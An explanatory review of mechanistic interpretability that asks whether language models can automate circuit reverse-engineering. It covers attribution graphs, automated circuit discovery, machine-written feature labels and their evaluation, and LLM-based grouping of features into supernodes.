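# Can automation reverse-engineer the circuits of neural networks, or only label their parts?

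## How a circuit is reverse-engineered and what is in dispute

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers in a language model until it predicts text well, but leaves no record of what any of those numbers do. Researchers therefore try to find the parts of the trained network that produce a behaviour, work out what each part does, and explain how the parts work together. Language models can now do some of this work cheaply, but whether they can do the harder parts is disputed.

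### The parts of a network

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. MLP layers contain neurons, units that each have an activation, a number the network computes from the input. Attention layers contain attention heads, which move information from one token position to another.

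A circuit is the subset of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The parts can be individual neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and has to spread each concept over many of them. Much recent work therefore uses features instead. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activity that tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas.

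One way to obtain features is to train a transcoder, a substitute for a network layer that expresses the layer's computation through more readable, sparse features (only a few are active at a time). In March 2025 a team at the AI company Anthropic published two companion papers that use this technique. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The team's largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

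With the transcoder in place, the team could draw an attribution graph. This is a graph for one prompt. Its nodes are features or neurons, and its weighted edges estimate how much each node contributed to the next and to the output. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two. The edges that arrive at a feature add up to its total input, so the graph splits that input into shares.

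The method holds the attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why it came from that position. The transcoder is also an imperfect copy, and the graph represents whatever it fails to reproduce as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the real network. A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Automatic pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

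### The Dallas prompt in five steps

Reverse-engineering a circuit takes five steps: locating the parts that matter, labelling each part, grouping parts with the same role, composing a causal explanation, and testing it by intervention. Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with an example that shows all five. Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify Texas as the state containing Dallas and then Austin as the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

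The researchers located the parts by computing the attribution graph for this prompt and pruning it. They labeled each remaining feature by looking at text samples on which it is active and at the tokens whose probability it raises. Some features respond to Dallas, some to Texas, and some to the word "capital". Others, mostly in late layers, are easier to describe by the tokens they promote, and got labels such as "say a capital" and "say Austin".

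The researchers then grouped related features. The graph contained several features for Texas, including one that responds to Texan law and government. That difference could matter on another prompt but doesn't on this one, so they put the Texas features into one supernode, a group of nodes that they judged to play the same role. This let them explain the circuit with a few boxes and arrows. The "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, the "capital" group activates "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the probability of the answer. The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so on this account Haiku reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time.

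Labelling alone would produce a list of features: Dallas, Texas, capital, say a capital, say Austin. The list is accurate, but it fits two different mechanisms. In one, the Texas features cause Haiku to answer Austin. In the other, Haiku has memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, and the Texas features are active because the sentence concerns Texas but have no effect on the next word. Labels don't show which parts affect which others, or what would happen if someone changed a part.

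A label can even suggest the opposite of a part's effect. On the same prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that becomes active just before the word "Austin" but makes "Austin" *less* likely. They suspect that it helps regulate the model's confidence. Anyone who labelled it from text samples alone would have taken it for another "say Austin" feature. Ameisen and colleagues made a related mistake when they studied addition. From text samples, they concluded that one feature represented sums ending in 5. When they plotted its activity over all sums of two numbers below 100, they found that it responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The feature belonged to an earlier stage of the calculation than they had thought.

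### Patching and steering

Researchers find out what a part does by changing it. In activation patching they replace a part's activation with its value from another input and see how the output changes. For the Dallas prompt a natural second input is the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which Haiku completes with "Sacramento". A researcher would run both prompts, save the activations from the Oakland run, and then rerun the Dallas prompt with one part overwritten by its Oakland value. If the answer stays at Austin, that part alone does not decide between the two capitals. If the answer moves towards Sacramento, the part carries information about the place. In symbols, let M be a score such as the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento", a the part's original activation and a + δ its value from the other prompt. The effect of the patch is then

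Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Steering needs no second prompt. The researcher multiplies a part's activation by a factor and tests the effect on the output. A factor of 1 leaves the part unchanged, 0 switches it off, and a negative factor pushes it the opposite way. Lindsey and colleagues mostly used negative factors. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. They then combined steering with a second prompt. They suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". That swap should not have worked if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

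The evidence for the main arrows is good but coarse. It is stronger because the researchers fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. But they changed whole groups at a time, and Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically tried several layers for an intervention and kept the one with the largest effect. Their graphs predict single effects many layers downstream much less well.

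Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using plain neurons instead of transcoder features. They traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model, and the neurons fell into six groups that matched the categories from Haiku. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the groups but not for the "state" group, even though its label was sensible and the tracing had marked its neurons as important. The team also examined a neuron whose machine-written description was 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. Over a set of 50 such questions, steering this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state (from Austin to Texas, say) in most cases. The description covers when the neuron is active but gives no reason to expect that effect.

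### Where the researchers' hours went

In the 2025 work, a person picked the prompt and a computer then did the locating. A computer also ran the interventions, but people decided which groups to change, how strongly, and what to expect. The three steps in between were largely manual. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from machine-written labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They tried clustering algorithms for the grouping, but none could produce the full range of groups their explanations needed. They therefore grouped by hand, which they describe as "labor-intensive".

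Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person could often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes and usually had the overall picture after one to two hours, with validation taking additional time. These estimates apply to the prompts on which the method worked, and it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One or two hours is short enough for a case study but far too long for examining a model's behaviour on thousands of prompts, which is why researchers have tried to automate the manual steps.

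The public tools divide the work between software and people in the same way. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models whose weights anyone can download. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the graph and displays it in a browser, where a person can annotate it and then check the annotation by setting features to chosen values. In the Llama study, too, an algorithm located 257 neurons for the Dallas question, and Arora and colleagues then picked by hand the 23 with the most meaningful descriptions.

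### Locating without a language model

Automated methods for locating circuits are older than attribution graphs, and the first ones used plain search. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers who found circuits by hand had followed a common routine. They chose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a measure of success and how finely to divide the network. Then they patched connections one at a time and removed those that made no difference. The team's algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the patching. Working backwards from the output, it replaces each connection's value with the value from a contrasting prompt and measures how much further the circuit's output probabilities drift from those of the full network. If the extra drift is below a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes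 the connection.

The best-known test used GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is strong evidence that ACDC rarely keeps connections that don't belong to the circuit, but weaker evidence that it finds the whole circuit. On other tasks it missed parts, especially those that work against the correct answer. Its results also depended on the threshold, the measure and the contrasting prompts. Conmy and colleagues claimed to have automated only one step of the routine, and left explaining the parts to people.

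Search of this kind is slow, because every candidate needs its own run of the network. Attribution patching gets an estimate for all candidates at once from a gradient, which is the rate at which the score M changes as an activation changes. It multiplies that rate by the size of the patch:

estimated Δ = ∇M · δ.

The estimate would be exact if the score changed linearly with the patch. Zhang and Wang (2026) worked out in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the leading error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H measures how sharply the score curves, and that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched part. Earlier corrections included only the curvature of the part itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature and almost unrelated to it. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by computing the missing term for the parts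 where it looks unreliable. A version that applies the correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

How well does automatic locating work by now? The usual yardstick is MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built from four tasks and four language models plus a small network with a known circuit. It scores a circuit by its faithfulness. The evaluator replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt and asks how much of the full network's preference for the right answer survives:

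faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full network) − m(empty circuit)),

where m is that preference. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone shows the same preference as the whole network. The best method on average was a refinement of attribution patching that takes the gradient at several points between the two inputs.

Surprisingly, exact patching did not always give the best results. In one task, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". With the small model Qwen-2.5, exact patching was 0.49 away from perfect faithfulness on this task, averaged over circuit sizes, compared with 0.02 for the gradient method and 0.72 for a random choice of connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest one reason is that the exact method is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests connections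 one at a time, which may be a poor guide to what happens when many are removed at once.

Later methods have improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a public competition on the benchmark, in which three teams submitted eight methods for locating circuits. Averaging several methods helped, and so did discarding connections whose estimated effect switched between positive and negative across samples, but the organisers saw "no clear winner". Arora and colleagues have since reported the best attribution results on the benchmark for RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear operations with linear stand-ins when calculating gradients and needs a single backward pass.

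None of these methods uses a language model as a researcher, and none produces a written explanation. They also depend on choices that a person makes beforehand. The most important is the contrasting prompt, which largely defines what the circuit is for. With Oakland as the contrast, the search looks for parts that distinguish one state from another, but if the contrasting prompt asked for the state's largest city, it would look for the parts that handle "capital".

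### Two views of what automation can reach

Researchers generally agree that algorithms can locate parts and that language models can label them. They disagree about whether automation can also do the remaining steps: grouping the parts, composing the explanation, and designing a test that could prove the explanation wrong.

On the more ambitious view, automation can work out mechanisms as well as label parts. Once the parts have labels and the edges have weights, a language model can read the graph. An intervention takes a few lines of code, and its result shows whether a guess was right. A language model that chooses and runs experiments on another network and revises its hypotheses from the results (an interpretability agent) could therefore repeat the process that the Anthropic researchers carried out by hand, for far more prompts. Human performance isn't an especially high standard to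 meet either, as the mislabelled addition feature shows. Ameisen and colleagues concluded from that error that finer distinctions in domains less tidy than arithmetic may require "superhuman autointerpretability methods", among other things. Lindsey and colleagues expected AI-generated hypotheses and automatic validation to contribute to the field.

On the more sceptical view, automation mainly makes shallow annotation easier. Labelling only requires summarising some examples. Grouping depends on the claim the researcher wants to make, which is why Ameisen and colleagues say they have no single rule for it. Composing an explanation requires deciding which few of several hundred nodes matter most, and sometimes requires a concept that isn't in the graph. For example, suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The attribution graph shows that the model outputs "Sally"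 because "Sally" came earlier. It leaves out the more interesting part, that an attention head located the word that had followed "Aunt" before, because the method holds attention fixed. Researchers knew about this mechanism from previous work on such heads. A system that only described the graph would produce a fluent account that omitted it.

Lindsey and colleagues give this side some support, since they expect that forming the hypothesis will often be the hardest step. They also write that "Interpretability is ultimately a human project", but this is weaker support than it looks, because they mean that people must be able to understand and trust the results, which is compatible with machines doing all of the work.

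Finding the circuit behind a behaviour that nobody has yet explained, or one that a network's builders deliberately put there, would separate the two views better than rediscovering a published circuit. Rediscovery is ambiguous because a language model may have read the answer. The Dallas circuit, for example, has been public since March 2025. An agent that completes a circuit has also done less than it seems if people chose the prompts, the contrasts and the groups.

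The most direct test is to give one system only the labels and another the full causal explanation, then compare how well they predict the effects of interventions that neither has seen. If the explanation doesn't make the predictions more accurate, it was only annotation. A large improvement from an explanation that a machine composed without help would be strong evidence against the sceptical view that automation can only label parts.

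A high faithfulness score would not be enough. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic methods, including ACDC, had found in language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed less often with the full model's behaviour on new prompts. Part of this is expected, because the score compares whole probability distributions while the check on new prompts mostly compares final answers. A more troubling cause the researchers found is that an evaluator replaces the signals around a circuit to score it, which creates conditions that don't occur in normal use and affects some circuits more than others. When the team restored selected original signals in 100 persistent cases where the score had favoured the wrong circuit, the ranking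 reversed in 96. An agent that searched for the highest score could choose the wrong circuit for the same reason, and it would do so faster than a person.

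## Labelling single neurons and features with language models

Labelling was the first of the five steps that researchers handed to language models. A language model can read the passages on which a neuron is active and look for what they have in common, as a person would. Checking the label is harder, because nobody has the correct answer to compare it with.

### The first automatic labels

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 for both jobs. They collected text that strongly activated a neuron and asked GPT-4 for a short description of the pattern. They then gave the description to a model acting as a simulator, which had to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage without seeing the real values. This is explainer-simulator scoring, and the score is the correlation between the two lists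 of numbers:

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²),

where aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulator's prediction, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "She flew to Paris yesterday" are 0, 2, 0, 8 and 0. Given the label "names of cities", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10 and 0. Both lists average 2, and their correlation is 60/√(48 × 80), so the label scores about 0.97 although it misses the weak response to "flew". Given the label "verbs of motion", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, and the label would score exactly 0. A real score covers many passages, usually a mixture of random ones and ones that activate the neuron strongly.

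OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, and most of the labels were poor. According to OpenAI's announcement, just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored at least 0.8, and GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote. Part of the problem was that a neuron with several unrelated meanings has no short description. The team could raise the scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples and having it revise the label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

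### From neurons to millions of features

Later work mostly labels features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder, but it learns to reproduce a network's activity at one point rather than a layer's computation. One autoencoder can have hundreds of thousands of features, so the price of labelling each one matters.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a public pipeline for labelling features, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, the open model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct receives 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a label. The team put the cost at $200 for a million features. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

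At these prices, checking labels costs more than writing them. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700 per 100,000 features even with Llama as the simulator, so Paulo and colleagues replaced it with easier tasks. In detection, a model uses the label to predict which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it uses the label to predict whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Each costs roughly $600 to $700 per 100,000 features. They also tried two cheaper scores, one based on how well the label helps a model predict the text and one on the similarity between label and passage.

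By these measures, the machine labels are about as good as human ones. Llama's labels had a median accuracy of 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, compared with 75% and 74% for human labels of 100 features. Randomly assigned labels got 51%. Human labels scored slightly higher than Llama's on the older simulation measure (0.36 against 0.29).

The scores still depend on which passages the explainer sees. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range of activations showed that the feature also responds to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character, and including these raised the fuzzing score from 80% to 95%. Labels with high simulation scores can have the same kind of error. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the 10% of its sampled Llama neurons whose labels had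 the best simulation scores. These neurons were more likely than the whole sample to respond strongly to text unrelated to their labels.

### Does an agent write better labels?

A one-shot label depends on the passages the explainer happened to see. An interpretability agent can write new text to test its guess, which is closer to what a careful researcher does. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) keeps several competing labels for a feature. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the network. It then ranks the labels on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the gap between activations on the two sets of prompts. It looks at where the best label did badly, proposes revisions and repeats the process.

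In Google's Gemma-2 models, a revised label ranked above the one-shot label for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a consistent improvement. However, each one-shot label was ranked against up to four revisions. If all five labels were equally good and the ranking were random, a revision would come first 80% of the time. The two stronger models' win rates are close to that figure and GPT-4o mini's is below it, so they are not evidence that revising a label improves it on average.

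The individual cases are more convincing. One feature had the one-shot label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", and all four revisions added that the text was informal French. For another feature, quite different labels (code and equations, medical research terms) kept scoring about equally well, and the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning. But the scores are noisy even in these cases. Two of the French revisions had nearly identical wording, yet the test prompts for one separated the activations by 1.39 standard deviations in the right direction, and those for the other by 0.72 in the wrong direction.

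The agent also worked on plain neurons in a weight-sparse transformer, a small model whose neurons are easier to interpret because it was trained to have mostly zero connections. Other researchers had analysed by hand how this model closes quotation marks in Python code and identified four important neurons. Given prompts sorted into 16 kinds of Python syntax, the agent's search found two of the four. It missed one because that neuron responds to both single and double quotes, and the search looked for neurons that distinguish between them. The agent then labelled 14 neurons, and its labels predicted their activity on new prompts with 75% accuracy on average, though this test included no one-shot labels for comparison. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando contrast the agent's two minutes with about one researcher-day for the manual analysis, but the researchers spent that day analysing the circuit,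 while the agent found only two of its neurons.

In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne gave Claude Haiku 4.5 tools for testing hypotheses and steering features, and compared it with the one-shot pipeline of Paulo and colleagues on 27 Gemma-2 features. The agent did no better on average, scoring 81.6% to the pipeline's 83.8%. Expert researchers who investigated the same features by hand averaged 67.6%.

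The experts' result reflects the scoring method more than the experts' skill. Their labels included edge cases and effects on the output, which made them harder for a model to apply as a yes-or-no rule. An expert described one feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. This label scored 55% on detection, while a machine label that described only the preceding text scored 85.5%. The agent could have discovered such effects by steering but rarely did, because these findings didn't raise its score. With only 27 features and one small model, this is not strong evidence about agents in general, but it does show that an agent can learn to leave out effects on the output when its only target is a score of this kind.

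### When a feature is active and what it causes

The scoring formula uses only the neuron's real and predicted activations, not the network's output. The label "names of cities" would therefore score 0.97 whether the invented neuron above made the model more likely to write "France", made it less likely to, or had no effect. OpenAI acknowledged this limitation in 2023 with the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

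The label also doesn't show what activated the feature. A feature for Texas can be active because the word "Texas" appears in the prompt or because an earlier part of the network inferred that Dallas is in Texas. Only the second would be a step of reasoning, but both would get the same label and score.

The text that activates a real feature can differ greatly from the text the feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active on text about business competition and makes the model more likely to write about war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two, but neither could be guessed from the other. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines a feature with the automatic label "references to coffee". The feature responds to and promotes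 the token "coff", which is also how "coffin" begins.

In the first systematic test of neuron labels by intervention, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined the GPT-4 labels from the OpenAI project. They found that even the most confident labels had high error rates, and that the neurons they described had little or no causal effect of the kind the labels implied.

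Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested newer labels on thousands of features in four models. They had a model write text while they steered the labeled feature, then while they steered each of two random features. A judge model saw the label and had to pick the matching set of texts, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Labels written from activating passages generally did worse on this test than labels written from the words a feature promotes, but better at predicting when the feature was active. The gaps reached 15 to 30 percentage points. For features from MLP layers, the judge picked correctly only 45% to 50% of the time, even with labels from the better methods. The team admits that the test is noisy, because steering too weakly changes nothing and steering too strongly produces nonsense.

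There is no single failure rate, partly because the studies count different things. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 19 of 50 one-shot labels to be faulty, including seven that described the input when the feature was about the next word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both of their tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. Features that are easy to label from text may even have effects that are slightly harder to label. Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between how well a label predicted a feature's activity and how well another label, written from the feature's effects, described what it did to the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) similarly reports that features whose activity closely matches their associated words are relatively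 poor for steering.

These results count against labels made from activating text, but they are weaker evidence against automation, because a person who saw only that text would have missed the same things. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also produced the better labels automatically. In one method, they multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into word scores, then had a language model summarise the highest-scoring words. Combining this kind of evidence with activating text usually gave the best results on both tests.

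Human checking therefore helps only if it brings in evidence that the automatic process lacks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *DECODE* that language models now both write and grade the labels, with no outside standard, and they built a system that directs experts to the doubtful cases. It looks for faults such as a pair of features that split a single concept at an arbitrary boundary. Each label looks accurate by itself, so the fault shows only when the two are compared. But the experts judge the labels from activating passages and scores, without steering anything, so they could approve a label that is wrong about a feature's effect.

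Steering also has to cover more than one setting. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer" (statements such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings"). Amplifying it removed the disclaimers and made the model write like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. A feature in Gemma-2 showed the same switch more cleanly. A search through 50 Qwen features found no other coherent case, because the model's text had usually broken down by the time its style changed. Such switches may therefore be uncommon, or they may be hard to detect.

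Their other experiment matters more for circuits. They took three Qwen features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos" and asked the model for a tomato soup recipe and instructions on changing a tyre. Suppressing any one of the features left the answers intact. When they suppressed all three together, the sentences kept their grammar but lost their content, with placeholders where the ingredients and tools should have been. A strict automatic check found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, but in only 6 of 2,400 after changes of the same size in random directions. The three labels have nothing to do with soup or tyres, and testing the features one at a time would have missed the effect.

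## Grouping the parts of an attribution graph from their labels

Anthropic's researchers grouped the features of an attribution graph into supernodes by hand. The simplest way to automate this step is to show a language model all the labels and ask it to sort them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tried this in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, and they treat the resulting groups as hypotheses about a network, not as finished explanations.

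### Sorting labels in three passes

The team studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, and used the *circuit-tracer* library to compute and prune each graph. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then labelled every feature left after pruning, based on five passages that activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. The tokens give some evidence about the feature's effects. GPT-5 mini labelled a feature active on "Texas" as "Texas (state)", and one active on words like "in" and "from" before place names as "say capital city".

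GPT-5 mini sorted these labels into supernodes in three passes. In the first pass, it received the 50 features with the most influence on the output, proposed named groups and left out features that seemed irrelevant. In the second, it went through the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly adding them to existing groups. In the third, it dropped irrelevant groups, merged equivalent ones and moved misplaced features. Every pass included the original prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, so GPT-5 mini could base the groups on differences that mattered for that prompt. On the Dallas question, for example, it might merge several Southern states into one group but keep Texas separate.

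The whole procedure costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for a denser graph with about 585. The same job can take a person one to two hours.

People still contributed a lot by writing the instructions, which run to several pages. Under these instructions, GPT-5 mini should separate features that promote a word from features that represent it, discard most grammatical patterns, and keep intermediate reasoning steps and competing answers. The instructions even list neighbouring states among the things to keep. Such rules come from experience with earlier graphs, but the researchers had to write them only once, whereas manual grouping has to be redone for each graph.

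### How the groups compare with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with those in 15 graphs that people had annotated for *circuit-tracer*. A language model wrote a description of each group from its members' labels, and they scored the description with two tests. In feature detection, a model has to pick the one label out of ten that belongs to the group, so guessing would score 10%. In text detection, it has to pick the five passages out of ten that activate features in the group, so guessing would score 50%.

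| Who grouped the features | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |

The 50-feature setting is the fairer comparison because its groups are about as large as the human ones. The higher score with all features may partly reflect an easier test. The wrong options come from ungrouped features, and fewer of those are closely related to a group once GPT-5 mini has sorted all the features.

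Both scores measure whether a group has a common theme that a reader can recognise. Neither uses the graph's edges or requires any change to the network. Feature detection also favours the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same labels that appear in the test. People sometimes group features on other grounds. For example, Anthropic's researchers put a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" into a Michael Jordan group, because it shared a property that mattered on that prompt. Such a grouping can describe the circuit correctly and still lower the score.

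The human and automatic groups do about equally well on text detection, which uses passages instead of labels. With Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups did very slightly better than the full automatic ones. The automatic groups are therefore about as coherent as the human groups, but the evidence that they are better is weak.

Patel and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which the right answer was known. They wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the unstated middle step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, GPT-5 mini left a suitable feature in the graph ungrouped, and in the last, the pruned graph had no such feature.

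This is a good result on an easy case. GPT-5 mini presumably learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, and it was given both the question and Gemma's likely answers. It only had to identify the features whose labels mentioned Texas.

The team also steered the groups it had found. Setting a group to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling it raised that probability, even on questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. The groups therefore affect the answer. Doubling is better evidence than zeroing, because damaging a circuit can remove an answer regardless of what the damaged features represent.

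The method also needs parts with clear labels. When Patel and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma's plain neurons, GPT-5 mini placed 22% of them in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features. On the question about Burlington, only the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont.

### Addition

The important steps in answering a question about a capital involve topics that are common in text, such as Texas, but the steps of addition do not. Anthropic's researchers had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel pathways, one that works out the last digit exactly and one that estimates the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts to see whether the groups would show similar pathways.

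A language model classified the names of all 1,885 groups, and only 12 referred to an arithmetic mechanism. About two-thirds of the names referred to symbols in the prompt, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and most of the rest referred to a number as the output. Other groups had names like "year digits" and "digits and currency".

Yet the groups from 20 of these graphs scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A set of features that all respond to the digit 4 is coherent and easy to describe, but it explains almost nothing about how a model adds. Patel and colleagues also conclude that groups can score high without revealing a mechanism.

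The problem probably starts with the labels. Five passages of ordinary text may show that a feature responds to digits in dates and prices, but its role in addition becomes clear only when someone systematically varies the two numbers being added, as Anthropic's researchers did when they corrected their own mislabelled feature. If the labels leave out that role, sorting them can't recover it. The instructions to use everyday words and avoid groups based on a token's form may have made things worse.

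The team suspects better descriptions and grouping instructions could fix this. They had no human annotations of these graphs, so it is also unclear how much of Haiku's mechanism a person would have found in Gemma, a much weaker model.

### Searching a thousand Wikipedia graphs

At a few cents per graph, researchers can look for interesting mechanisms without choosing a behaviour in advance. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off where Gemma's top guess for the next word was right but not nearly certain. Annotating graphs of this size for all of them would cost about $50. GPT-5.4 rated every annotated graph on five criteria, including whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept and whether the mechanism would surprise a knowledgeable person. The team used the ratings to select ten graphs, read them, and found two interesting.

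One graph came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continues with "Fork". The prompt doesn't mention water, but many of the active features concern rivers and streams. Gemma went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so the researchers suggest that it was already planning to mention a river. The other prompt ended with "won the Academy Award for Best". Gemma's most likely continuations were all award categories, and the graph had a separate group for each.

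The river example can't be called planning until an intervention tests it. The features might only reflect that "North Fork" is usually the name of a river, without affecting what Gemma writes after "Fork". Patel and colleagues present the search as a proof of concept and did not steer these groups.

The rating instructions also limit what such a search is likely to find. Four of the five criteria give findings from Anthropic's 2025 work as examples, and both selected graphs resemble mechanisms described there. The fifth criterion covers anything else of interest, but the search may still be better at finding new instances of known mechanisms than at finding new mechanisms. The team does not report checking a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so nobody knows how many of them were interesting.

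### Grouping by responses to new prompts

A researcher can also group features by how they behave on text written for the purpose. In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) has a language model list the concepts in a prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and write short test sentences about them, called probe prompts. After a person reviews the sentences, the software runs them through Gemma and records where each feature is most active.

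Fixed rules assign each feature a role based on these responses. A feature that peaks on the same content word almost every time, or on a family of related words, counts as representing that word or concept. One that is active across most of the sentence counts as representing a relationship. One that usually peaks on a function word such as "is", and sits in layer 7 or later, counts as promoting a nearby content word, so a feature that peaks on "is" before "Austin" gets the name "Say (Austin)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

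Birardi set the thresholds by hand, but anyone can check which rule put a feature in its group. The test sentences can also improve on a poor label. One feature in the Dallas graph was automatically labeled "AssemblyCulture", but on the test sentences it behaved like a feature related to Texas, and the passage that activated it most was a Texas government document.

Birardi scored the resulting graphs with two standard measures, Replacement and Completeness. Both count any feature outside the chosen groups as unexplained. Replacement is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens through grouped features. Completeness is the average share of each node's input that comes from grouped features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

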